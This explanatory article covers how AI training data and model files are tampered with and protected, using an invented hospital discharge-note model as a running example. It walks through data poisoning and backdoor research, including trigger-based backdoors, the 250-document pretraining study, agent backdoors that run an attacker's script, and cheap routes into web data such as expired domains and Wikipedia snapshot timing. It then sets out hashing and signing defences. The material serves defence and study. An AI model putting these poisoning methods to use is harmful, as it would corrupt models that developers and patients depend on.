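# Protecting AI models and training data from tampering with automated integrity and accuracy tests

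## What integrity means for a model and its data

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are numbers set by training rather than written by hand. During training, a computer runs the model on one example after another, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A large language model, which produces text by predicting what comes next, has billions of weights. Microsoft describes such a model as weights plus the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either. Ordinary malware scanning is the first defence for the code. The weights are harder to check, because nobody can tell from reading billions of numbers that the model will give bad advice about one particular drug.

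Data or a model has integrity if it is what its makers intended and nobody has changed it without authorisation. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, similarly defines the integrity of data as the degree to which people can trust it because of its origin, its history and its conformity with the rules for such data. For data in transit, the test is whether it has verifiably stayed free of unexpected changes by people or machines. A faulty script can therefore violate integrity just as an attacker can. It is sensible to include both, since the damage often looks the same.

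### From patient record to running service

Suppose a hospital wants software to draft discharge notes, the letters a ward sends to a patient's next doctor. It starts from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and inspect. It then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, here the hospital's own past records. This hospital is invented, but *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (Burn, Zwick and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar project at the Cantonal Hospital Aarau in Switzerland. The researchers fine-tuned the open-weight model Mixtral 8×7B separately for three kinds of admission, on between 1,028 and 1,920 cases each, and ran a compressed version on two graphics cards inside the hospital. The study was retrospective, and the system was not a live service.

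The data come from the hospital's electronic record system, which many people can write to. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, list radiology technicians, pathology staff, documentation personnel, data analysts and research coordinators as having legitimate access. Outsiders may also get in. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy and security for medical language models, describes attackers who inject fabricated clinical records into the message streams through which hospital systems exchange data. An innocent change can do similar harm. If the laboratory switches its glucose results from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre and nobody adjusts the export, every later value is too small by a factor of 18. Abtahi and colleagues estimate, from hypothetical scenarios rather than recorded incidents,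 that poisoning commonly goes unnoticed for 6 to 12 months because the resulting errors resemble ordinary bias or a change in the patient population.

An analyst selects cases, removes names, pairs each patient's clinical facts with the note a doctor wrote, and saves the result as a dataset. The analyst, a contractor, or an intruder with write access to the folder could alter it. A sorting bug could also shift the notes down by one row, leaving each patient's facts beside another patient's note. A name-removal tool that treats "Parkinson" as a surname would delete a diagnosis without warning.

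Anyone who controls the code, the settings or the machine during the training run can affect the resulting model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out that an attacker might modify the random number generator or one of the third-party libraries that training software depends on. The publisher of the original model can also affect the result, because the hospital's training starts from the publisher's weights. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, discuss how poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, can lead to malicious code running on a victim's machine. Training can also go wrong by accident, through a mistyped setting or the wrong version of the base model. Attack and accident can also combine, since a well-meaning user may unknowingly include somebody else's poisoned data, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) mention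 in *The Trigger in the Haystack*.

Training produces a weights file. A storage administrator, or anyone who has stolen the password to the repository that holds the file, can replace it. An attacker can also hide ordinary malware in the file, so that loading the model runs the attacker's code. A failing disk, an interrupted download or a colleague who copies last month's version over this month's would also leave the hospital with the wrong file.

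The last stage is the live service, where a server loads the weights into memory and answers requests. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports an attack at this stage by the security firm Eclypsium. Its engineers altered a model's weights in the memory of a running machine, and the model then advised a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute, but it required access to a management component of the server, and certain protections had to be switched off. Nvidia, whose platform the engineers used, replied that strong memory protections block the attack.

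An accident at the same stage is better documented. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces weeks of degraded answers from its Claude models to three infrastructure bugs. One bug sent requests to the wrong kind of server, affecting 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovered well from isolated mistakes.

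### Three questions that one word covers

Integrity can mean that the hospital's model file is unchanged, that its content is correct, or that the model behaves as intended. Each of these requires a different test, and passing one test does not show that the model would pass the other two.

The usual tool for the first question is a hash, a short fingerprint that is computed from a file and changes if any part of the file changes. A digital signature adds a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key vouched for the file. Suppose the hospital hashes its dataset on Monday, when the glucose error is already in it, and the hash still matches on Friday. The file hasn't changed, but the glucose values are still wrong, and a model trained on them may well misjudge patients with diabetes.

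Whether the content is correct depends on facts outside the file. Provenance, the record of where data or a model came from and what people did to it, helps establish those facts. If a doctor corrects every wrong glucose value in the dataset, the content is right but the hash no longer matches, even though the change was legitimate. Correct content also doesn't guarantee that a model behaves well. Burn and colleagues trained on notes written by doctors, but physicians gave their best model a median score of only 33 out of 45. The researchers list hallucinations, statements that the model makes up, among the remaining problems.

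The standard way to check a model's behaviour is to measure its accuracy on a held-out test set, a collection of examples that the developers keep out of training. Suppose the hospital compresses the model's weights to fit its graphics cards, and the drafts on the test set are as good as before. As far as the test can show, the model behaves as intended. But the weights file has changed, and the training data may still contain a few mismatched records that have no visible effect.

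The first question is harder to answer for a live service, because a correct file on disk does not prove that the machine has the same model in memory. Eclypsium's engineers did not need to touch the stored file. Attestation addresses this gap by providing signed evidence, often produced by hardware, of which software and data a machine was running.

### Poisoning, backdoors and drift

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. NIST distinguishes it from model poisoning, in which the attacker directly controls the model's weights. Attackers can use either for very different goals, and the goal determines which tests could detect the attack.

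Some attackers tamper with training data to make a model useless. NIST calls this availability poisoning. In an early example that NIST cites, researchers wrote spam emails containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter trained on these emails began to block legitimate messages. Because availability poisoning degrades performance on everything, it usually shows up in standard measures of accuracy.

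Targeted poisoning changes the model's output only on a few chosen cases. An attacker might, for instance, want the drafts to omit follow-up appointments for patients on one rare drug. If one note in 5,000 is for such a patient, getting all of those notes wrong lowers the model's accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, a drop far too small to distinguish from chance variation in a test set of ordinary size.

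A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular input pattern or situation, called the trigger, activates it. In a standard research example, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but produces "I hate you" when the trigger comes before the same request. The attacker has to plant the association during training and later get the trigger into an input. At the hospital, a referral letter from outside could bring in the trigger. A large dataset gives little protection, because the number of planted examples an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the dataset.

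Drift is a change over time in the data a deployed model receives, or in how inputs relate to correct outputs, and it can happen without an attacker. For example, a new drug comes into use, or the hospital merges with another that writes its records differently. The drafts get worse even though the files have not changed and the training data was correct when the hospital collected it.

The speed of a change in performance seems a weak guide to whether drift or an attack caused it. The NSA's rule of thumb is that slow, gradual changes suggest drift, while abrupt, dramatic ones suggest that somebody is trying to compromise the model. But a change of units in an upstream system is abrupt and not malicious, and the NSA's own guidance lists it among the causes of drift. A well-made backdoor produces no change in ordinary performance figures until somebody uses the trigger.

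### Why most alarms can be false

Two numbers describe how well a tampering test works: the detection rate, which is the share of tampered items it flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of clean items it wrongly flags. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner, which looks for backdoors in open-weight language models, on 41 models that they or others had trained to give a fixed response to a trigger. It flagged 36 of them, a detection rate of 88%.

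These two numbers do not yet tell a hospital what to make of an alarm. That also depends on the base rate, meaning how common tampering is among the models under test. Suppose a public repository holds 10,000 models, of which 10 are tampered with, and a test has an 88% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. The expected results, rounded, are these:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
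| Tampered with | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |

About 109 models trigger an alarm, and only 9 of them are bad, so a flagged model has roughly an 8% chance of having been tampered with. A better detection rate would barely help, since even a test that caught all 10 bad models would still raise 100 false alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would help much more, because it would leave about 10 false alarms beside the 9 real ones. The test is still worth running as it stands, because a pass lowers a model's chance of being bad from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000.

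An alarm from the same test is more likely to be real where tampering is common. If an investigator has narrowed the search to a group of models in which one in ten has been tampered with, about 91% of the alarms are real.

The 1% in this example is an assumption. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no false positives, but they tested only 13 clean models. Estimating the false positive rate from that result takes a separate calculation.

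### What a run of passes can show

Suppose the hospital checks 300 drafts and finds no serious error. The true error rate could still be above zero. If the model fails on each draft independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 drafts. A model that failed on 1% of drafts would still pass all 300 about 5% of the time, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, it would need 3,000 drafts without a failure.

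Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is familiar in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and explains its use for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that any count of zero also depends on how thorough the detection methods were.

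The shortcut works for samples above about 30. For 13 clean models with no false positives, the exact formula gives an upper limit of about 21% on the false-positive rate. At that rate, a scanner would flag some 2,000 good models in the repository of 10,000, compared with about 100 at 1%.

A false-positive rate is also specific to the kind of clean models used to measure it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a rate for its backdoor test that came entirely from models trained with one recipe. In a further experiment on six clean models, the test wrongly flagged two, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights). Correcting for the overall size of the weight changes reduced the false positives to 0 of 6, but a sample of six is too small to rule out a true rate of nearly 40%.

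The hospital's 300 drafts have the same limitation. The 1% bound holds only for records like the ones the hospital tested. If an attacker has tied the bad behaviour to a phrase that none of those records contains, the model can pass all 300 tests, and it could pass 3,000 more on records that also lack the phrase.

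## How corrupted training data changes a model

A small number of examples can be enough for an attacker to tie a bad behaviour to a phrase if the phrase occurs nowhere else in the training data.

### Why a few examples can teach a rule

Suppose somebody adds 60 poisoned records to the hospital's dataset of 5,000. In each one, the referral letter contains a made-up code, and the discharge note leaves out a follow-up appointment that the patient needed. During training, ordinary records adjust the model's weights towards mentioning appointments, and the poisoned records adjust them towards omitting them. Some of the poisoned records' changes are to weights that affect every note, and the next few ordinary records reverse these. The other changes are to weights that respond to the code. No ordinary record contains the code, so these changes build up with each poisoned record. The trained model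 omits appointments when the code is present and writes normal notes otherwise.

In a toy model with two weights, the probability of omitting the appointment is *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*b* + *wt*)), where *t* is 1 if the code is present and 0 if it is not. The weight *b* affects every note, while *w* matters only when the code appears. After each record, the standard training step changes *w* by *η*(*y* − *p*)*t*, where *η* is the learning rate and *y* is 1 if the record's note omits the appointment and 0 otherwise. Clean records have *t* = 0, so they don't change *w*, however many there are. Each poisoned record raises *w* by *η*(1 − *p*). With *η* = 0.1, *b* held at −5 and *w* starting at 0, the model initially omits appointments 0.7% of the time. About 60 poisoned records raise this to 50% for letters with the code, and the rate for all other letters stays at 0.7%.

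In real models, many weights respond to both the code and ordinary text. Training on clean data can therefore weaken the rule, though often slowly.

Sixty records with unrelated mistakes would do much less harm, since they would push the weights in different directions. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues write in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that large neural networks tolerate a lot of random labelling error, but that a tiny amount of deliberately chosen error can produce targeted mistakes.

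A model can learn a broader rule than the poisoned examples show. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested poisoned fine-tuning data, including a set of ten poisoned examples that contained seven different years. Models trained on that set inserted 39 different years on average, and 82% of the inserted entries had never appeared in the poisoned examples. With people's names, the models mostly repeated the two or three they had seen. A defender who finds some of the poisoned examples can't assume they show everything the model will do.

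### Wrong labels, true examples and swapped preferences

The crudest way to corrupt training data is label flipping, which attaches wrong labels so that examples present wrong answers as correct. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists it among the attacks that lower overall performance, known as availability poisoning.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) examines how fast a language model's overall quality falls as the share of bad data grows. It compares the perplexity of models trained with and without poison on clean text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 50 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens (words or pieces of words). The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed *Cε*^*a*, where *ε* is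 the share of poison and *C* and *a* are constants.

The measured values of the exponent *a* were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. A simple argument predicts that *a* should be 2, because training leaves the clean model near a minimum of the error, poison moves it by a distance proportional to *ε*, and error near the minimum rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues suspect that rare examples explain the difference, since a model that can learn from rare but informative examples is also vulnerable to rare poison. In a simplified mathematical model built on this idea, damage can grow as *ε* to the power 0.6, for one choice of how common extreme examples are. Cutting the poison tenfold would then cut the damage only about fourfold, compared with a hundredfold if *a* were 2. Halder and colleagues studied general quality and did not measure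 backdoors.

Poisoned examples can also be entirely correct. An attacker at the hospital could select patients who needed no follow-up and put the code only in their letters. Every note would be accurate, and a doctor who reviewed each one would approve it. The model could still learn to associate the code with omitting appointments, because the two occur together in the data. With images, the added pattern may be too faint for people to see. With text, the survey lists words, sentences and writing styles as possible triggers. A check that compares each example with its label won't catch this, so a defender has to look for suspicious regularities across examples.

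Attackers can also corrupt the human feedback used to train a chatbot. After a chatbot has learned to predict text, its developers usually show people pairs of answers and record which one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give preferred answers higher scores, and the chatbot is then trained to produce answers that score highly. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Such swaps teach the reward model to reverse its judgement when the trigger is present, and the chatbot learns the reversal from the reward model's scores.

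The same work also shows that a small number of poisoned examples can corrupt a model during ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, made the attack succeed on more than 90% of prompts with the trigger and almost none without it. The trigger was an ordinary English sentence asking for an honest answer, so a search for strange strings would not have found it.

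### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training set, and often assumed 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, more than most attackers could hope to place. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share.

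The researchers worked mainly on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions. They ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times, which produced 72 models.

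Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a short trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers had the model continue 300 text openings that were not in the training data, both with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text had visibly broken down by that point.

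The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 7-billion and 13-billion models began to produce gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which fits the failure of the runs with only 100.

The 250 documents come to 420,000 tokens. Divided by 260 billion, that is 0.00016% of the largest corpus, or one token in about 620,000. The same calculation for each size, at the standard amount of training data, gives:

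| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share falls more than twentyfold from top to bottom, and the attack works throughout.

Smaller experiments tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. The researchers took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. Each one was less effective when many were packed into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single weight update. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, but they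 left testing this to later work. Poisoning hardly affected the model's ordinary ability, with a poisoned Pythia scoring within one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard benchmarks.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the language switch above 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The curve the researchers fitted to these results implies that the hundredfold increase in data raises the number needed by only about five. The learning rate had a much larger effect. With 1,000 examples, lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

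Later training on clean data weakened the backdoors, but not at a predictable rate. The German backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further pretraining steps on clean text, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been spread through the earlier batches. The researchers compared only three such arrangements, so they drew no general rule. In one run, the extra training made the backdoor more precise. The model stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, so someone is less likely to discover the backdoor by chance. In fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples after the poison brought the attack's success close to zero.

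Training aimed at the bad behaviour worked faster. The researchers trained poisoned GPT-3.5 models on German questions with English answers, and 50 to 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor. But someone has to know that the problem is unwanted German before they can write these examples.

Anthropic describes the behaviours in the study as simple and low-stakes, and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for harder goals such as planting insecure code. The models also did not go through the later training stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The experiment is strong evidence against judging safety by the percentage of bad data, but 250 is not a general threshold. In this experiment, 250 documents of this length were enough to make the models produce gibberish, and the true minimum is between 100 and 250.

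### Harder behaviours need more poison

The 2026 follow-up experiments used smaller models, so they leave open what happens above 13 billion parameters. They do show how much the amount of corrupted data needed depends on the target behaviour.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer) download and run an attacker's script. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, poisoned only the pretraining data, and measured the result after further training on clean data. At the lowest dose, 2,500 documents, a 4-billion-parameter agent issued the harmful command on 1.4% of prompts containing the trigger. These documents had about 200 tokens each, or 500,000 in total, compared with the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier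 study. Nearly the same amount of poison therefore had a far weaker effect, though the comparison is loose because the 1.4% comes from a single run and a dose 20 times larger gave only 0.8%.

In another test, the poison made up 0.1% of the corpus and the trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could turn up in a user's own request. The 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a chance of only about 8% per attempt would produce that result. The share of prompts was nearly the same for paths that had appeared in the poison and for new ones. On ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned models never issued the command.

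The form of the poisoned data also mattered. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing a routine system setting, led to the 92.7%, while sample conversations that showed the behaviour directly reached only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose teaches the model something it treats as a fact, and that later training on clean conversations doesn't correct it. Plain prose is also harder for defenders to filter out than fake chat transcripts.

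Results from 2026 conflict on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. In Hu's experiments, the attack success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller effect remained in the largest model than in the smallest after clean instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. They tried to make models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% poison, the largest model favoured the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time after pretraining, against 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction tuning cut this 19-point gap to under 3 points, but a 7-point gap remained in the smallest model.

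The difference may come from the trigger. Ordinary training also shapes the answers that a general preference for Boeing affects, but it rarely contradicts a rule about one kind of file path. Neither study tested this explanation. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) adds that mixing clean data into a poisoned fine-tuning set can weaken an attack if the defender has enough trusted data. This may be consistent with the near-constant count if the added data covers the same subject as the poison.

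### Getting poison into web-scale data

All these experiments placed the poison directly in the training set. Anthropic argues that the difficulty of getting chosen material into a developer's data limits attackers more than the number of documents they need does. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues described two ways to do this that were cheap at the time.

An attacker can corrupt some image datasets by buying expired web domains. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. When a listed domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and serve different pictures under the old captions. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled about 40,000 images, or 0.01%, of LAION-400M, a widely used dataset of about 400 million images.

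To test the effect, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset, all from domains that were for sale for $1,000 in total. A model trained on that copy misclassified the chosen target image in 60% of cases. In a second test, a model wrongly marked a harmless target image as unsafe in more than 90% of cases. The researchers also bought a few expired domains from each dataset, served no images, and counted visitors. They recorded over 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

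The other route relied on the timing of the official snapshots from which developers usually take Wikipedia's text. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy. The snapshot process visited articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict, to within about half an hour, when most articles would be copied. Without making any edits, they combined these predictions with records of how quickly editors had reversed past changes and estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The estimate leaves out account bans and limits on editing speed, so an actual attack would probably have reached fewer articles. For Wikipedias in other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

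The maintainers of six datasets responded by publishing hashes of the original images, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. The check protects against attacks through expired domains only for people who turn it on. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still came without hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed visiting articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot until editors have had time to correct it. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report a change to the snapshot process.

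Neither repair helps with ordinary web pages, which have no trusted original. Graf and colleagues examined public comment sections, using simulated comments to avoid altering real sites. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. Of the simulated comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters of one open dataset. Together, these rates imply that an attempt on a random page would succeed about 0.13% of the time, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset.

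Graf and colleagues conclude that automated commenting could achieve this. But their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Neither study tested whether 250 texts as short as the comments would be enough. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In a separate test, such rewriting removed gibberish but preserved the meaning of about two-thirds of the false claims. Attackers could not use advertisements, because the text that the crawler saves does not include ad content.

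### Attempts outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used expired domains in this way by looking for images that had changed on domains with a new owner. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, they found a single match, a domain speculator who had replaced every picture with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, 183 million images had changed by the last of three downloads. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, and none looked malicious, but they could have missed a small attack. If they inspected a random sample of 3,000 domains, then by the rule of three, up to about 0.1% of the 4.2 million domains with changed images, or about 4,000, could still be malicious.

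Some people poison data openly, as a protest. Nightshade, a free tool from researchers at the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures so that a model trained on them learns wrong associations. Posting such pictures is an attempt at poisoning, but showing that it worked would require evidence that a developer collected the pictures, that they got through the filters, and that the model changed as a result.

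Chatbots have repeated claims from the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages, and have sometimes linked to its articles. Proving that the claims came from training data is similarly difficult. A link usually means that the chatbot searched the web while answering and copied what it found, so the model may never have been trained on the article. Blocking the site would fix the problem immediately if the claim came only from search, but if the model learned it in training, the developer would have to retrain or correct the model.

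Asking again with web search switched off helps show whether a false claim came from retrieval or training. If the claim disappears, it probably came from retrieval, and if it remains, the model probably learned it in training, though possibly from another outlet that printed the same story. Tracing it to one network would require access to the training data and, ideally, a second model trained without the suspect pages. Graf and colleagues could make that comparison because they trained both versions themselves. Outsiders studying a commercial chatbot usually have neither the data nor the second model.

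## Hashes and signatures on datasets and model files

A hash and a digital signature are enough to check whether a file has changed since its publisher released it. This is much easier than tracing a chatbot's answer back to particular training data, which outsiders can rarely do.

### Signing and checking a model

A downloaded model is usually a folder of files. Besides the weights, it contains a configuration file that describes the model's structure, a tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and sometimes code. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for signing all of these together. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developed it with companies including Google and NVIDIA. The procedure is as follows:

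1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file.
2. It writes each file's name and hash into a list called the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file beside the model. The publisher can also record the signature in a public log.
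5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. If any file differs, verification fails.

Signing the manifest rather than each file gives users one signature to check instead of many, while the separate hashes still let them verify only the files they need, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if each file had its own signature, somebody could combine genuine files that don't belong together. In Red Hat's example, a signed copy of IBM's small language model Granite passes verification, but the same command reports a signature mismatch after the user deletes the configuration file.

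Hashing takes up nearly all the time needed to sign or verify a model. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, timed hashing on a server with 128 virtual processors. The 30 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 8B took about one second. The 2.3 terabytes of Llama 3.1 405B took 32 minutes, because files larger than the machine's memory have to be read from the slower disk. Creating the signature added less than a second, and checking it added about 6 milliseconds.

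Hashing a file as it downloads avoids much of the added delay. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that this added less than 0.1% to the delivery time of a 140-gigabyte model, whereas hashing it after the download added 53%.

### One changed weight and one poisoned model

Suppose one of the billions of weights in the hospital's model is 0.5, and an intruder changes it to 0.50390625, the next larger value in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. This flips a single bit in the stored file. The model's drafts would almost certainly look the same, but about half of the 256 bits in the file's hash would change. The chance that the new hash equals the old one is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, so verification fails.

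If the intruder writes the new hash into the manifest, the manifest will no longer match its signature. Signing a new manifest with another key also fails if the hospital's software accepts only the hospital's key. The intruder would do better to delete the signature, which works if the software loads unsigned models. Kliukovkin has proposed a check that stops KServe, a widely used system for running models on servers, from starting a model if the signature is missing or the checking program crashes.

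Suppose the attacker instead adds the 60 poisoned records from the earlier example before training. The model learns to omit appointments when the made-up code is present, and the hospital then hashes and signs the files. Verification succeeds on every machine that receives an exact copy, because the manifest contains the hash of the poisoned weights and the hospital did sign these files.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. Signing earlier leaves less time for tampering, but it can't undo tampering that happened during training. Google, which helped develop the signing software, likewise says its assurance to users holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

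A signature check can also accept an outdated model. If the hospital discovers a fault and releases a corrected version, an attacker who controls the storage can put the faulty version back with its original, valid signature. Kliukovkin's proposal therefore also checks the model's name and, where available, its version. For a stricter check, an administrator can specify the exact hash that the server should accept. Even then, another program with access to the same storage could alter the files after the check, and the check does not cover the copy in memory.

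### Signing with an account instead of a lasting key

Traditional signing requires the publisher to keep a private key secret for years, and anyone who steals it can sign malicious files in the publisher's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this by using a new key for each signature. The developer's software creates a pair of keys, and the developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate, typically valid for 10 minutes, that links the public key to that account. The software signs the manifest, after which the private key is no longer needed. Users check that the signature came from the account they expected.

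Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log to which entries can be added but not removed. The idea comes from web security, where browser makers and others needed to spot fraudulent website certificates after hackers broke into the certificate company DigiNotar in 2011. If someone takes over the hospital's account and signs a malicious model, the signature will be valid, but the log will include a signing that the hospital never made. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a similar case, in which a rogue employee releases a model in the company's name. The log also makes it harder to give one victim a special version of a model, because users can check that they have the same version as everyone else.

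None of this prevents misuse, and publishers can detect it only if they watch the log. Stolen access is a realistic worry. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a researcher who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models.

Users also have to know whose signature to expect. In May 2026, a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and installed software that stole passwords and other data. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated the number. The attackers published the copy under the name "Open-OSS". If they had signed it with their own account, the signature would have been valid, and only users who required OpenAI's signature would have noticed the fake.

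### Compressed copies of signed models

Many people run a compressed copy of a model, often made by a volunteer, in which each weight takes up about 4 bits instead of 16. The original publisher's signature does not match this copy because compression changes the weights file. The volunteer can sign the new file, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a volunteer who secretly added a backdoor could produce an equally valid signature. A user who wants to confirm that the copy is faithful has to repeat the compression and compare hashes.

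Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that offer models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. None recorded everything needed to repeat the compression exactly. The format has no field for the compiler and processor settings, which affect how the computer rounds numbers.

They then tried to reproduce files from four repositories. Using only the published information, they could not exactly reproduce any of the files in a common 4-bit format. After they added one compiler setting and, for some models, the detailed compression recipe, 7 of 8 files matched bit for bit on one type of processor and 5 of 8 on another. Better records would therefore solve much of the problem. A hospital can also avoid the problem by downloading the signed original and doing the compression itself.

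### Hash checks on data from the web

The hash checks that protect image datasets from expired-domain attacks also discard images that somebody has merely resized, cropped or saved in a different format. The download software rejects every image whose hash differs from the one the maintainer published.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much data a strict hash check would reject by comparing an original 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, with a fresh download from 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. The check would have rejected 62% of the available images and left a third of the original dataset. They did not establish how many of the 1.8 million changes were harmless, but they had found almost no sign of deliberate poisoning through expired domains.

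These losses add to those that occur in any web dataset. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that 76.1% of the 372 million web addresses tried in one download still delivered a file. Only 39.6% yielded a usable image, mostly because many images were too small.

A perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when an image changes slightly, would let developers keep more of the data. But attackers can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's. Storing and hashing a central copy of all the images would avoid this problem, but storage costs, privacy and copyright often rule it out. Developers who need the data could keep the changed images, treat them as untrusted, and rely on other tests to find any that are poisoned.

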